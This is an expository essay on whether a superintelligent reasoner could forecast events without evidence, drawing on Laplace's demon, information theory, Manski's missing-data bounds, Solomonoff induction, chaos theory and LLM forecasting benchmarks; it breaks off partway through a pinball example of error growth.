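# Can superhuman reasoning foresee events without information? Intelligence, evidence and the limits of prediction

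## What it means to foresee without information

Forecasting means assigning probabilities to events whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know. A forecast combines evidence, which here means observations that bear on the question, with the reasoning that turns those observations into a probability. Researchers disagree about how far better reasoning can replace missing evidence. The answer matters for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would think far better than any human, because a system that could foresee most events would be very hard to surprise.

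Suppose a person of extraordinary intellect entered a sealed room a year ago, with a good library but no contact with the outside, and her country held an election yesterday. She knows the parties, last year's polls and how governments in similar economic conditions have usually fared, so she can work out which side was likelier to win, perhaps more accurately than anyone outside could have a year ago. But she has no information about the campaign, which took place after she entered. If the leading candidate fell ill in the spring and withdrew, she can give that a small probability, as she can many other accidents, but no amount of thought will show her which accident occurred. Few people would dispute this, but it is harder to say how much greater intelligence would improve the forecast. If an ordinary expert in that room would give the true winner a 55% chance, would a far better mind give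 60%, or 90%?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe a common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human performance in nearly every domain. They point out that the headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even an unlimited mind soon hits a low ceiling. They looked for low ceilings in prediction because a superintelligence would seem to have an unusually large advantage there, which makes any ceiling more surprising. They grant that many tasks do leave plenty of headroom.

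### Three meanings of the phrase

"Without information" can describe three quite different situations, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for the others.

Taken literally, "without information" means without any observations. A forecaster in this state would have logic, mathematics and perhaps a preference for simple hypotheses, but it would not know that countries or elections exist. Nobody can build and test such a forecaster, so the only evidence about it comes from probability theory.

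The woman in the sealed room is much better off. She has stored knowledge, which is everything she learned before the door closed, and lacks only current evidence, the observations that people have made since. Language models make this situation easy to reproduce. A language model is a program that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous body of text, and it picks up a great deal about the world in the process. Its training text stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Researchers can ask it about events after that date, first with its stored knowledge alone and then with recent news added. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) did this with eight recent models and 287 questions, and access to retrieved documents improved the accuracy of all eight. With models trained only on text from before some much earlier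 date, researchers can extend the same test to cover decades of events.

Another kind of forecaster has very little current evidence but reads it extremely closely. Examples include a well-known thought experiment about three video frames of a falling apple, and cases in which scientists inferred something unseen from a few measurements. This forecaster is limited by how much information the observations contain and how precise they are, which is partly a question for physics. Even if a brilliant mind could infer a law of motion from three frames, it would not follow that it could name the winner of yesterday's election.

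Two other bodies of evidence cover the opposite case, in which forecasters have plenty of data. Large studies of human lives and live forecasting contests show how much error remains.

### Laplace's intelligence

The best-known picture of perfect foresight comes from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of every being in it at one instant, and can also analyse these data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

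Laplace's demon has much more than intelligence, so a machine may not come close to him just by being clever. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three powers that the demon has. Let $x_0$ be the true state of a system now, and let $f_t$ be the rule by which it changes over a time $t$, so that its future state is $y = f_t(x_0)$. The demon can calculate $f_t(x)$ for any state and any time, as fast as he likes (computational omniscience). He also knows the true rule $f_t$ (dynamical omniscience) and the true starting state $x_0$ (observational omniscience).

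Only the power to calculate is a power of reasoning. The other two are knowledge about the world, so for the question of foresight they can be grouped together as the facts. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability and any amount of computing power and memory, while still being bound by physical law. This definition includes the power to calculate but does not specify which facts the superintelligence knows.

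Frigg and colleagues give Laplace's demon two apprentices to show how prediction suffers when some of the demon's abilities are missing. Both can calculate without limit. The Senior Apprentice also has the true laws, but her observations are noisy, so she knows the starting state only within a margin of error. The Freshman has noisy observations and an imperfect model. A superintelligence would begin as something like the Freshman. It could become more like the Senior Apprentice, because a good reasoner can infer laws from observations and a very good one may need fewer observations to do so. But the exact present state of the world has to be measured, and in a chaotic system even tiny measurement errors come to matter, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

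Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon's intelligence. A few paragraphs later, he says that probability is relative "in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post on the passage, calls the demon a straw man, set up to introduce the real point that ignorance makes probability necessary. This explanation of why Laplace introduced the demon fits the text well, but "straw man" seems too strong, since he plainly did believe that every event follows from the state before it.

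Laplace's favourite example of successful foresight relied on both information and calculation. Edmond Halley recognised that the comet of 1682 was the one observed in 1531 and 1607, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and after what Laplace calls immense calculations he put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the return as a confirmation. Clairaut had produced a more precise date without any new sighting of the comet, so calculation can replace some observation. This worked because he already had records of earlier passages, a tested law of gravity and a system with few important moving parts, whereas someone forecasting an election has nothing comparable.

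One objection to this picture is that the future may not be fixed. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that a system in a given state can have several different futures. If so, even the demon could not be certain what will happen. The division between calculation and facts would remain, because in a world of real chance, as Frigg and colleagues note, the demon would make perfect probability forecasts.

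### Knowing everything, and knowing everything that follows

The most that reasoning alone could deliver is what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one already knows. This is less than omniscience, which means knowing every fact. The term comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, where logical omniscience has mostly been a problem because the standard systems imply that anyone who knows a set of axioms also knows every theorem, however remote. Real people don't, as the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, a founder of the field, observed in 1962. Someone who knows $p$ "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the two statements are complicated.

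Standard epistemic logic treats agents as logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they know. This is unrealistic for humans but useful for modelling a perfect reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out a version in which an agent knows a statement when it is true in every possible world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. In the entry's example, Zoe knows that the hen is in the yard because the hen is there in every world compatible with her information. She does not know whether the dog is there, because it is in the yard in only some of those worlds. Although Zoe is logically omniscient, she cannot find out where the dog is by thinking more, but she could by looking out of the window.

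The woman in the sealed room is in Zoe's position. Even if she worked out everything that follows from what is in her library, her knowledge would still be consistent with either candidate winning.

Logical omniscience would be a considerable ability. Someone who had it and knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, and would immediately see any discovery that follows from results scattered across a thousand papers. Those who expect a superintelligence to forecast far better than people do can reasonably argue that humans miss many consequences of what they already know. But logic cannot settle how many of those consequences bear on elections, wars or prices.

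### Two kinds of error

Forecasts are expressed as probabilities, so the same distinction needs a version for degrees of belief. Irreducible error is the forecast error that remains after perfect reasoning on a given body of evidence. Reasoning error is the extra error that comes from using that evidence imperfectly. For example, the best forecast for a fair coin toss is 50% heads. That forecast always has some irreducible error, because the coin lands on one side or the other. A person who says 80% heads because the last four tosses came up tails adds reasoning error.

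Error is "irreducible" only relative to the available evidence. The best possible forecast of a coin toss may improve if we film the coin leaving the thumb and measure its speed and spin. Only better evidence, not better reasoning, can shrink this kind of error, a claim that can be made exact in probability theory. Much of the disagreement about superintelligent forecasting is over how much of today's error is irreducible and how much comes from faulty reasoning. If most of it is reasoning error, a better mind could improve forecasts a lot.

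Real failures often combine missing evidence with poor reasoning. In one of Brenner's examples from the history of espionage, the United States did not fly its U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything of the kind before. The missing evidence explains why they could not know, but not why they settled on the wrong answer, and a better reasoner might have kept the possibility open. In another example, the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Brenner presents this as a problem of closed minds that AI cannot overcome, and he may be right about whether leaders would listen. But the forecast itself seems to have failed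 almost entirely because of poor reasoning, which a better reasoner would correct.

### The forecaster's tools

A forecaster with little information usually starts from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. If the governing party won seven of the last ten comparable elections, 70% is a sensible first guess, which the forecaster then raises or lowers based on details of the present case. The woman in the room can do the same, except that she can't learn the recent details.

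Good forecasters are also calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing little. Someone who gives the base rate for every election may be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one election from another.

Studies of AI forecasting mostly compare the machines with prediction markets or with people who have strong forecasting records. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 62 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 62%. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) read Polymarket prices this way. When a question has several possible answers, they rescale the prices so that the probabilities add up to one. A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts have repeatedly been among the most accurate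 in scored contests. The word is a registered trademark of the company Good Judgment, so some papers write "expert forecasters" instead.

One of those papers, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), also shows how researchers give models current evidence. Lu used questions from July 2024 onwards from Metaculus, a forecasting site. One of the models, GPT-4o, had a knowledge cutoff at the end of September 2023, so on its own it lacked at least the last nine months of news. For each question, Lu gave every model short summaries of 30 news articles, reaching back up to 60 days. Other researchers let the model search for evidence itself. In Forecast-Dojo, a model can search a news archive that shows nothing dated after the day of the forecast, open the articles it finds, and run calculations in code.

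### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ yes/no questions, with forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ if the event happens and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 the mark to beat on yes/no questions.

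The squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lu gives the example of a forecaster who faces two days, one wet and one dry. Forecasting a 90% chance of rain on both days gives an average score of 0.41 (Lu prints 0.455 because of a slip in one step). Forecasting 60% gives 0.26, and 50% gives 0.25. Statisticians also call the score "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

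Some studies use a different version of the score, which adds up the squared differences over all the possible answers and so runs from 0 to 2. Equal odds on $K$ options then score $1-1/K$, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question (instead of 0.25), 0.75 for four options and 0.9 for ten. These scores aren't comparable with those from the yes/no version. Even within one version, Lu warns, scores from different sets of questions are only loosely comparable, because some sets are harder.

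Forecast-Dojo uses the summed version, in which lower scores are better, and 190 of its 230 test events have more than two options. Equal odds scored 0.771, while market prices scored 0.498, a good result on that scale. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.650 from stored knowledge alone and 0.554 with the research tools. Stored knowledge therefore improved its score by 0.121 over equal odds, and the tools improved it by another 0.096. Without tools, four of the 12 models did worse than equal odds, including Kimi K2.5 by very little (0.773) and gpt-oss-120b by much more (0.896). Missing news cannot explain a gap as large as gpt-oss-120b's, because assigning equal odds requires no news.

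## What probability theory says reasoning can and cannot add

Philosophers argued that reasoning cannot replace observation long before anyone could quantify the claim. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of a 1748 book, David Hume imagined Adam, the first man, with powers of reason that were "entirely perfect" from the start but no experience. Hume argued that Adam could not tell from the clarity and flow of water that it would drown him, or from the light and warmth of a fire that it would burn him.

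Hume's reason was that a cause and its effect are separate events, so examining one, however closely, will not reveal the other. Suppose you had never seen anything fall, and someone was about to let go of a stone. You could imagine the stone going down, going up or staying where it was. None of these involves a contradiction, so you could not rule any of them out by logic alone. In geometry, by contrast, people can discover Pythagoras's theorem by thought alone, because denying it contradicts the axioms.

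Hume also denied that mathematics could make up for missing experience. Mathematics helps people apply a law of motion to a particular machine, he argued, but they must first learn the law from observation. Clairaut's work on Halley's comet fits this description.

The argument is convincing about Adam in his first minute, but it applies much less to him that evening, after he has watched water pour and fruit drop. A perfect reasoner might learn an enormous amount from one afternoon. To say how much, we need a way to measure how strongly evidence bears on a question.

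### Entropy and the data processing inequality

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, provided the measure in 1948. Let $Y$ be the outcome that a forecaster wants to predict. Its entropy is

$$H(Y)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)}$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss with a 90% chance of heads has 0.47 bits, and an event that is sure to happen has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid E)$ is the average entropy that remains once the forecaster has learned the evidence $E$. The difference between them, $I(Y;E)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid E)$, is the mutual information, which is the amount that the evidence reveals about the outcome.

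Now let $F$ be a forecast that somebody works out from $E$. The working may take a second or a century, and it may include random guesses. What matters is that the forecast depends on the outcome only through the evidence, so anyone who already has $E$ learns nothing further about $Y$ from seeing $F$. We can add up the information in $E$ and $F$ together in two orders:

$$I(Y;E)+I(Y;F\mid E)=I(Y;F)+I(Y;E\mid F)$$

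The second term on the left is zero, for the reason just given, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(Y;F)\le I(Y;E)$. This is the data processing inequality, and it means that the forecast carries no more information about the outcome than the evidence did. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts it informally: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it." Processing can produce new material, such as random noise, but that material is unrelated to $Y$.

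The inequality assumes that the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. A general can predict an attack without evidence about the enemy and then make the prediction true by ordering the attack.

Stored knowledge also counts as part of the evidence $E$, whether it is the library in the sealed room or what a language model retained from its training. A model that forecasts well without any news does not violate the inequality, because it already has plenty of evidence. The inequality alone also cannot show that the model must forecast badly. It proves that there is a ceiling but not how high it is, and nobody knows how many bits of information a good library contains about the winner of an election.

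### A coin with two possible biases

We can calculate the limit exactly in a simple case. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws one at random, without showing which, and asks for forecasts of the next toss.

Let $p$ be the probability of heads given everything the forecaster has seen, and let $f$ be the forecast. The expected Brier score is then

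$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is irreducible error, and $(f-p)^2$ is reasoning error, which vanishes when the forecaster states the right probability.

Before any toss, the two coins are equally likely, so $p$ is 50%. If the first toss comes up heads, by Bayes' rule the coin is 90% likely to be the one that favours heads, and the chance of another head is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A second head raises this to 89%, while a tail returns it to 50%.

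| Evidence | Best forecast | Best expected Brier score | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% heads | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One toss seen | 82% for the side that came up | 0.148 | 0.68 |
| Two tosses seen | 89% if they agree, 50% if not | 0.125 | 0.59 |
| The coin's identity | 90% for its usual side | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Without more evidence, no amount of reasoning can improve on the scores in the table, but poor reasoning can easily do worse. Someone who sees one head and declares that the next toss is certain to be heads has an expected score of 0.18 instead of 0.148, and someone who ignores the toss and sticks to 50% stays at 0.25. A superintelligence would beat both, but it could do no better than a student who knows Bayes' rule. This limit applies to the average over many such bets, so an overconfident forecaster may still get lucky on a single toss and score a perfect 0.

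The example is artificial because the forecaster already knows that there are two coins and exactly how each behaves. Nobody can describe elections that precisely, so outside games of chance we can only estimate the irreducible error.

### Estimating how much is forecastable

Peter Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, proposes making this estimate before choosing any forecasting method. He scores forecasts by log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If $p^*$ is the true distribution given the evidence and $q$ is the forecast, the expected penalty splits exactly:

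$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y)]=H(Y\mid E)+\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The conditional entropy is the irreducible part. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution, and better reasoning can shrink it to zero. A forecaster who knows only the base rates has an expected loss of $H(Y)$, so the largest possible gain from using the evidence is the mutual information. Catt calls this quantity forecastability. He credits the identity to earlier work in climate science and claims only to have drawn out what it means for forecasters. He gives the name "complexity futility" to the result that a more elaborate method can reduce only the reasoning error. The largest possible gain equals the mutual information only under log loss. Under the Brier score, irreducible error and reasoning error still separate, as they did for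 the coin, but the largest possible gain is a different number.

Catt considers a series in which each value is $\phi$ times the previous one plus random noise. For a forecast $h$ steps ahead, the forecastability is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\phi^{2h})$, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With $\phi=0.3$ it is 0.047 nats one step ahead and 0.004 two steps ahead, so hardly any method could beat the base rate beyond the next step. With $\phi=0.95$ it is 1.16 nats one step ahead and still 0.22 ten steps ahead. (Catt's text gives more than 0.5 at ten steps, which doesn't match his formula.) Forecastability doesn't always decline steadily. In his example of a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, this month's value carries almost no information about the value six months ahead but roughly half a nat about the value twelve months ahead.

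For questions with many possible answers, Catt uses Fano's inequality to calculate a minimum error rate from the missing information. With $M$ possible answers, anyone who has to pick one will be wrong with probability at least $(H(Y\mid E)-1)/\log_2 M$. If 16 candidates are equally likely to win a party's nomination, the entropy is 4 bits, and evidence that supplies 1 bit leaves 3. Any forecaster will then name the wrong candidate at least half the time, however well they reason.

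Catt found some evidence that these quantities matter in practice. Using more than 42,000 time series, he measured the mutual information between past and future values in the training data alone, then checked how well standard methods forecast the rest. For five of the six sampling frequencies, such as monthly or yearly data, series with more mutual information had smaller forecast errors, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.72. A companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), uses the idea to list the horizons at which modelling is worth the effort.

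But the estimate works well only when the series has at least 200 observations and the calculation uses no more than about three past values. It also measures only how well a series' past values predict its future ones, whereas a well-read forecaster also uses other information. So a retailer could use Catt's method to judge whether to expect much from a better sales model, but it doesn't measure how much an ideal reader of the news could know about next year's wars.

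### When more data of the same kind do not help

Another toss of the coin always helps on average, but some gaps in the evidence remain however much more data of the same kind we collect. Suppose a pollster asks a very large random sample of people whether they support a new law. If 70% answer and half of those say yes, supporters who answered make up 35% of the sample. The other 30% might all oppose the law or all support it, so true support could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A sample ten times as large leaves the range just as wide, because 30% of the new people won't answer either.

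The econometrician Charles Manski has worked on bounds of this kind since the 1980s. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives a much more extreme case from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled for an American election poll responded, and 54.4% of those who did backed Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who did not respond, his true support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%.

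Only assumptions or a different kind of data can narrow the range. Pollsters usually assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. This reduces the range to a single figure of 54.4%. A weaker assumption narrows the range without reducing it to a single figure. In the poll about the law, if support among the silent 30% is within five points of support among the rest, total support lies between 48.5% and 51.5%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

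Nobody who follows American politics would have taken 0.7% or 99.4% seriously, because previous elections have been close. Those past results are also evidence, although they come from outside the poll. A forecaster with a lot of stored knowledge can usually narrow the range further than the bounds alone do.

Dominitz and Manski draw a sceptical conclusion about superintelligence from the problem of missing data. They regard intelligence largely as the ability to decide which states of the world to take seriously, without ruling out plausible ones or giving credence to absurd ones. They don't count fast calculation, which people have done with devices since the abacus. They see no sign that today's machine learning will make machines better than humans at such judgements. The published methods they found for handling missing data mostly fill gaps with invented values and assume that data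 are missing at random, often in the belief that including enough other variables makes this assumption safe. Dominitz and Manski show there is no general reason to believe this. They allow that AI might someday find an approach that no human can currently imagine.

The argument that the bounds apply to every possible mind seems right, but the claim about machines rests on weaker evidence. That evidence concerns how researchers fill in missing data, and we can infer little from it about what an AI system could do if asked to reason about why people refuse to answer surveys. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could learn how non-respondents differ by combining follow-up studies with election results. A system that had absorbed every such study might well choose a better limit than five points, but it would still be relying on data that somebody had collected.

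### What thinking alone can settle

Hume held that many truths can be discovered by thought alone, and much of the case for superintelligent forecasting draws on truths of this kind. For example, someone who cannot compute the trillionth digit of pi should give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. Computing it gives the answer without a single observation. If the question is whether the digit is even, the calculation lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.

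This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because Shannon's theory assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient reasoner would never have been uncertain about the digit. The limits in the previous examples apply to such a reasoner, and ordinary minds may do much worse than those limits allow.

Ciphers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a spy intercepts a long message about an enemy's plans, encrypted with a modern cipher that uses a 128-bit key. Normally only one key will turn the message into sensible text. There are about $3\times10^{38}$ keys, so the spy cannot try them all. An unlimited reasoner could, and would be able to read the plans without any evidence beyond the intercepted message.

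Now suppose that the sender used a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. One possible key turns the message into "attack at dawn", another turns it into "retreat at six", and nothing in the message favours either, so no intelligence could read it. The spy would see no difference between this message and the one with the short key. Those who expect huge gains from superintelligent forecasting are in effect betting that the public record is like the message with the short key, and that a clever enough reader could work out next year's events from it. Sceptics think that most of the record is more like the message encrypted with the one-time pad.

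Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a way to measure what a limited reasoner can get out of evidence. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of forecasting rules that this reasoner is able to use. Define $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ as the lowest expected log loss that any of these rules can achieve without the evidence, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid E)$ as the lowest with it. The usable information is

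$$I_{\mathcal V}(E\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid E)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. When $\mathcal V$ is limited to rules that a spy could run in a lifetime, the encrypted message provides almost no usable information, even though its mutual information with the enemy's plans is high. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting the text increases the usable information. Usable information can be negative in individual cases, meaning that the model would have forecast better without the input.

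Information can be hard to extract from data even when nobody has encrypted it. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a set of measurements may determine an answer completely but in such a tangled form that a simple model gets little from it. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) proves an extreme version for quantum systems, using relative entropy, which measures how easily an observer can tell two states apart. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, some pairs of states have infinite relative entropy for an observer with unlimited computing power and zero for one with limited computing power, who cannot tell them apart.

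Some recent authors describe this as creating information by computation, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) calls it a violation of the classical inequality. Processing gives a limited observer access to structure that they could not reach before, but the same paper explains that the total amount of information does not increase.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a description of the learning method. By Shannon's measure of information, and by others that assume unlimited computing power, AlphaZero therefore learned next to nothing. The paper rejects this conclusion as absurd and proposes a new measure that computation can increase. This measure, epiplexity, is roughly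 the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data and store in a model.

AlphaZero shows that reasoning can far surpass the human level when the rules are known. But it learned only about the consequences of those rules, and no amount of playing against itself would teach it who will win the next world championship.

Limits on computing power would also restrict what a superintelligence could predict. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved it, that for some generators no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. A reasoner with unlimited computing power who had seen enough of the string could try every seed and usually predict the rest perfectly, for a Brier score near 0. If the cryptographers are right,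 any machine we could build would still score about 0.25, like everyone else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists such computational barriers, along with ignorance and imprecise measurement, among the reasons a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It adds that the barriers are often worst cases and that good approximate solutions may take much less computing power.

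### Solomonoff induction

A mathematical theory also describes how a reasoner with unlimited computing power, starting with no observations, should learn from those it makes. Such a theory has to deal with another of Hume's arguments. He held that even after long experience, logic does not entitle us to expect the future to resemble the past. Something that looks exactly like snow could, without contradiction, fall from the clouds and taste of salt. To predict anything, a reasoner therefore needs an assumption that connects what it has observed to what it has not.

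In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed to use simplicity. Write all observations so far as a string of bits $x$, and consider every computable hypothesis $\nu$ that gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to that string. Let $K(\nu)$ be the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff's method gives the observations the probability

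$$M(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Each additional bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's starting weight. Hypotheses then lose weight when they gave low probability to what is observed. The forecast for the next bit is a weighted average of the remaining hypotheses' predictions.

The method comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose that the observations really come from some computable process $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is itself one of the hypotheses in the sum, $M(x)$ is never smaller than $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. The total extra log loss from not knowing $\mu$ is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence. For a yes/no event the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half their divergence in nats, which gives

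$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities that Solomonoff's method and the true process give to the next bit being 1.

The two coins are a small example of this. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of one half, or one bit, so the bound is 0.35. Over an endless run of tosses, the extra Brier error from not knowing which coin it is adds up to about 0.29. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is 347, which averages less than 0.0004 per forecast over a million forecasts. It puts no useful limit on the first few hundred forecasts, because the error on each one can't exceed 1 anyway.

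This sum includes only reasoning error. If the true process is a fair coin, Solomonoff's method soon learns to predict 50% and keeps scoring 0.25 forever. The guarantee means that an ideal reasoner will eventually make nearly the best use of whatever it observes, and will do so quickly if the truth is simple. This is the theory behind hopes that a superintelligence could learn physics from very little data, such as three video frames of a falling apple. It gives less reason to hope that a superintelligence could predict an election winner this way, because the many particular facts that decide an election need a long description.

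No computer can carry out this method exactly, because finding $K(\nu)$ means finding the shortest program that does a given job, and some shorter programs will always still be running and might yet do it. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which programs will ever finish. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that rise towards $M(x)$, but nobody can tell how far below it they still are. Genewein and colleagues, who include two of the main developers of this theory, note that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily. They think training a very large model to predict text may be a limited approximation to the ideal, but they describe the arguments for this as neither complete nor conclusive.

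### Does a preference for simplicity assume knowledge of the world?

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the first of the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible world is equally likely, no method of learning does better than any other on unseen cases. Suppose that all sequences of 21 coin tosses are equally likely, and that the first 20 tosses have all come up heads. Only two sequences begin this way, one ending in heads and the other in tails, and they are equally likely. The 20 heads are therefore no evidence about the next toss, and predicting heads is no better than predicting tails. The same holds after any number of tosses, so under this assumption Hume's Adam could never learn from experience what to expect next.

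Solomonoff's method avoids this by giving more weight to worlds that shorter programs can produce. A program that prints 21 heads in a row is slightly shorter than one that prints 20 heads and then a tail, so after 20 heads the method assigns a higher probability to another head than to a tail. This preference for simplicity is controversial. Dominitz and Manski say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also object that people mean very different things by "simple", and note that the world contains both simple particles and complicated societies.

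Some preference among hypotheses is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many of them and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so all but a few must have very small weights. But this doesn't tell us which hypotheses to give the most weight. The natural argument for favoring short programs is that simple laws have worked well so far. That argument appeals to experience, and Hume had already objected that using past success to justify trust in the past is circular.

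The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. As Finzi and colleagues explain, changing from one universal computer to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, for any data. The constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other. It hardly matters after enough observations, but with very few it can matter more than anything else. One could design a universal computer whose shortest program prints tomorrow's newspaper. Solomonoff's method, if someone could run it on that computer, would give tomorrow's news a high probability before seeing any evidence, but only because the designer had put the newspaper in. On an ordinary computer, the method makes the much weaker assumption that the world has some pattern a fairly short program can capture, and this assumption includes no facts about any particular country or candidate.

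Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may cause practical as well as theoretical problems. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources that matter to us and training an approximate predictor on it. This would give the system more stored knowledge before its first forecast.

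## Why small errors of measurement limit prediction

Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would learn the laws of a simple system from relatively few observations, but it would still have to measure the system's present state. Often a small measurement error stays small. If you set a good clock one second wrong today, it will still be about one second wrong next month. But in a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, and a short formula gives the time before it makes a forecast useless.

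### How an error grows

Suppose that a forecaster knows the true laws and measures the starting state with a small error $d$. While the error remains small, its size after a time $t$ is roughly

$$d\,e^{kt}$$

where $k$ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. Let $D$ be the size of error at which the forecast becomes useless. The error reaches $D$ after a time

$$T=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{D}{d}$$

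If errors double every two days ($k$ is about 0.35 per day) and the starting error is one hundredth of $D$, the forecast lasts 13.3 days. Measurements ten times better extend it by 6.6 days, to 19.9, and the next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6. Forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error about $10^{55}$ times smaller than $D$, which no conceivable instrument could provide.

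Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns". They note that weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, and guess that forecasters have applied exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

Intelligence can also make $d$ smaller. A good reasoner can combine thousands of imperfect readings with the known laws to estimate the starting state better than any single instrument could. But if it got ten times more precision from the same readings, it would extend the forecast by the same 6.6 days as better instruments would.

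Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, states the formula for any algorithmic agent. Ganguly also argues, but only sketches a proof, that no such agent can work out its own horizon $T$ in every possible environment. This limit would make little difference in familiar systems like the atmosphere, where people can estimate the growth rate by experiment.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger worked through an example in a post for the research group AI Impacts. A player tries to keep a ball bouncing for as long as possible between three disks arranged in a triangle on a flat board. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the disks are $L=5$ cm apart.

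Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance $d$ to one side of its intended line. Because the disk is round, the ball meets it at a point where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least $d/R$. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is wrong by twice as much. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

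$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d=5d$$

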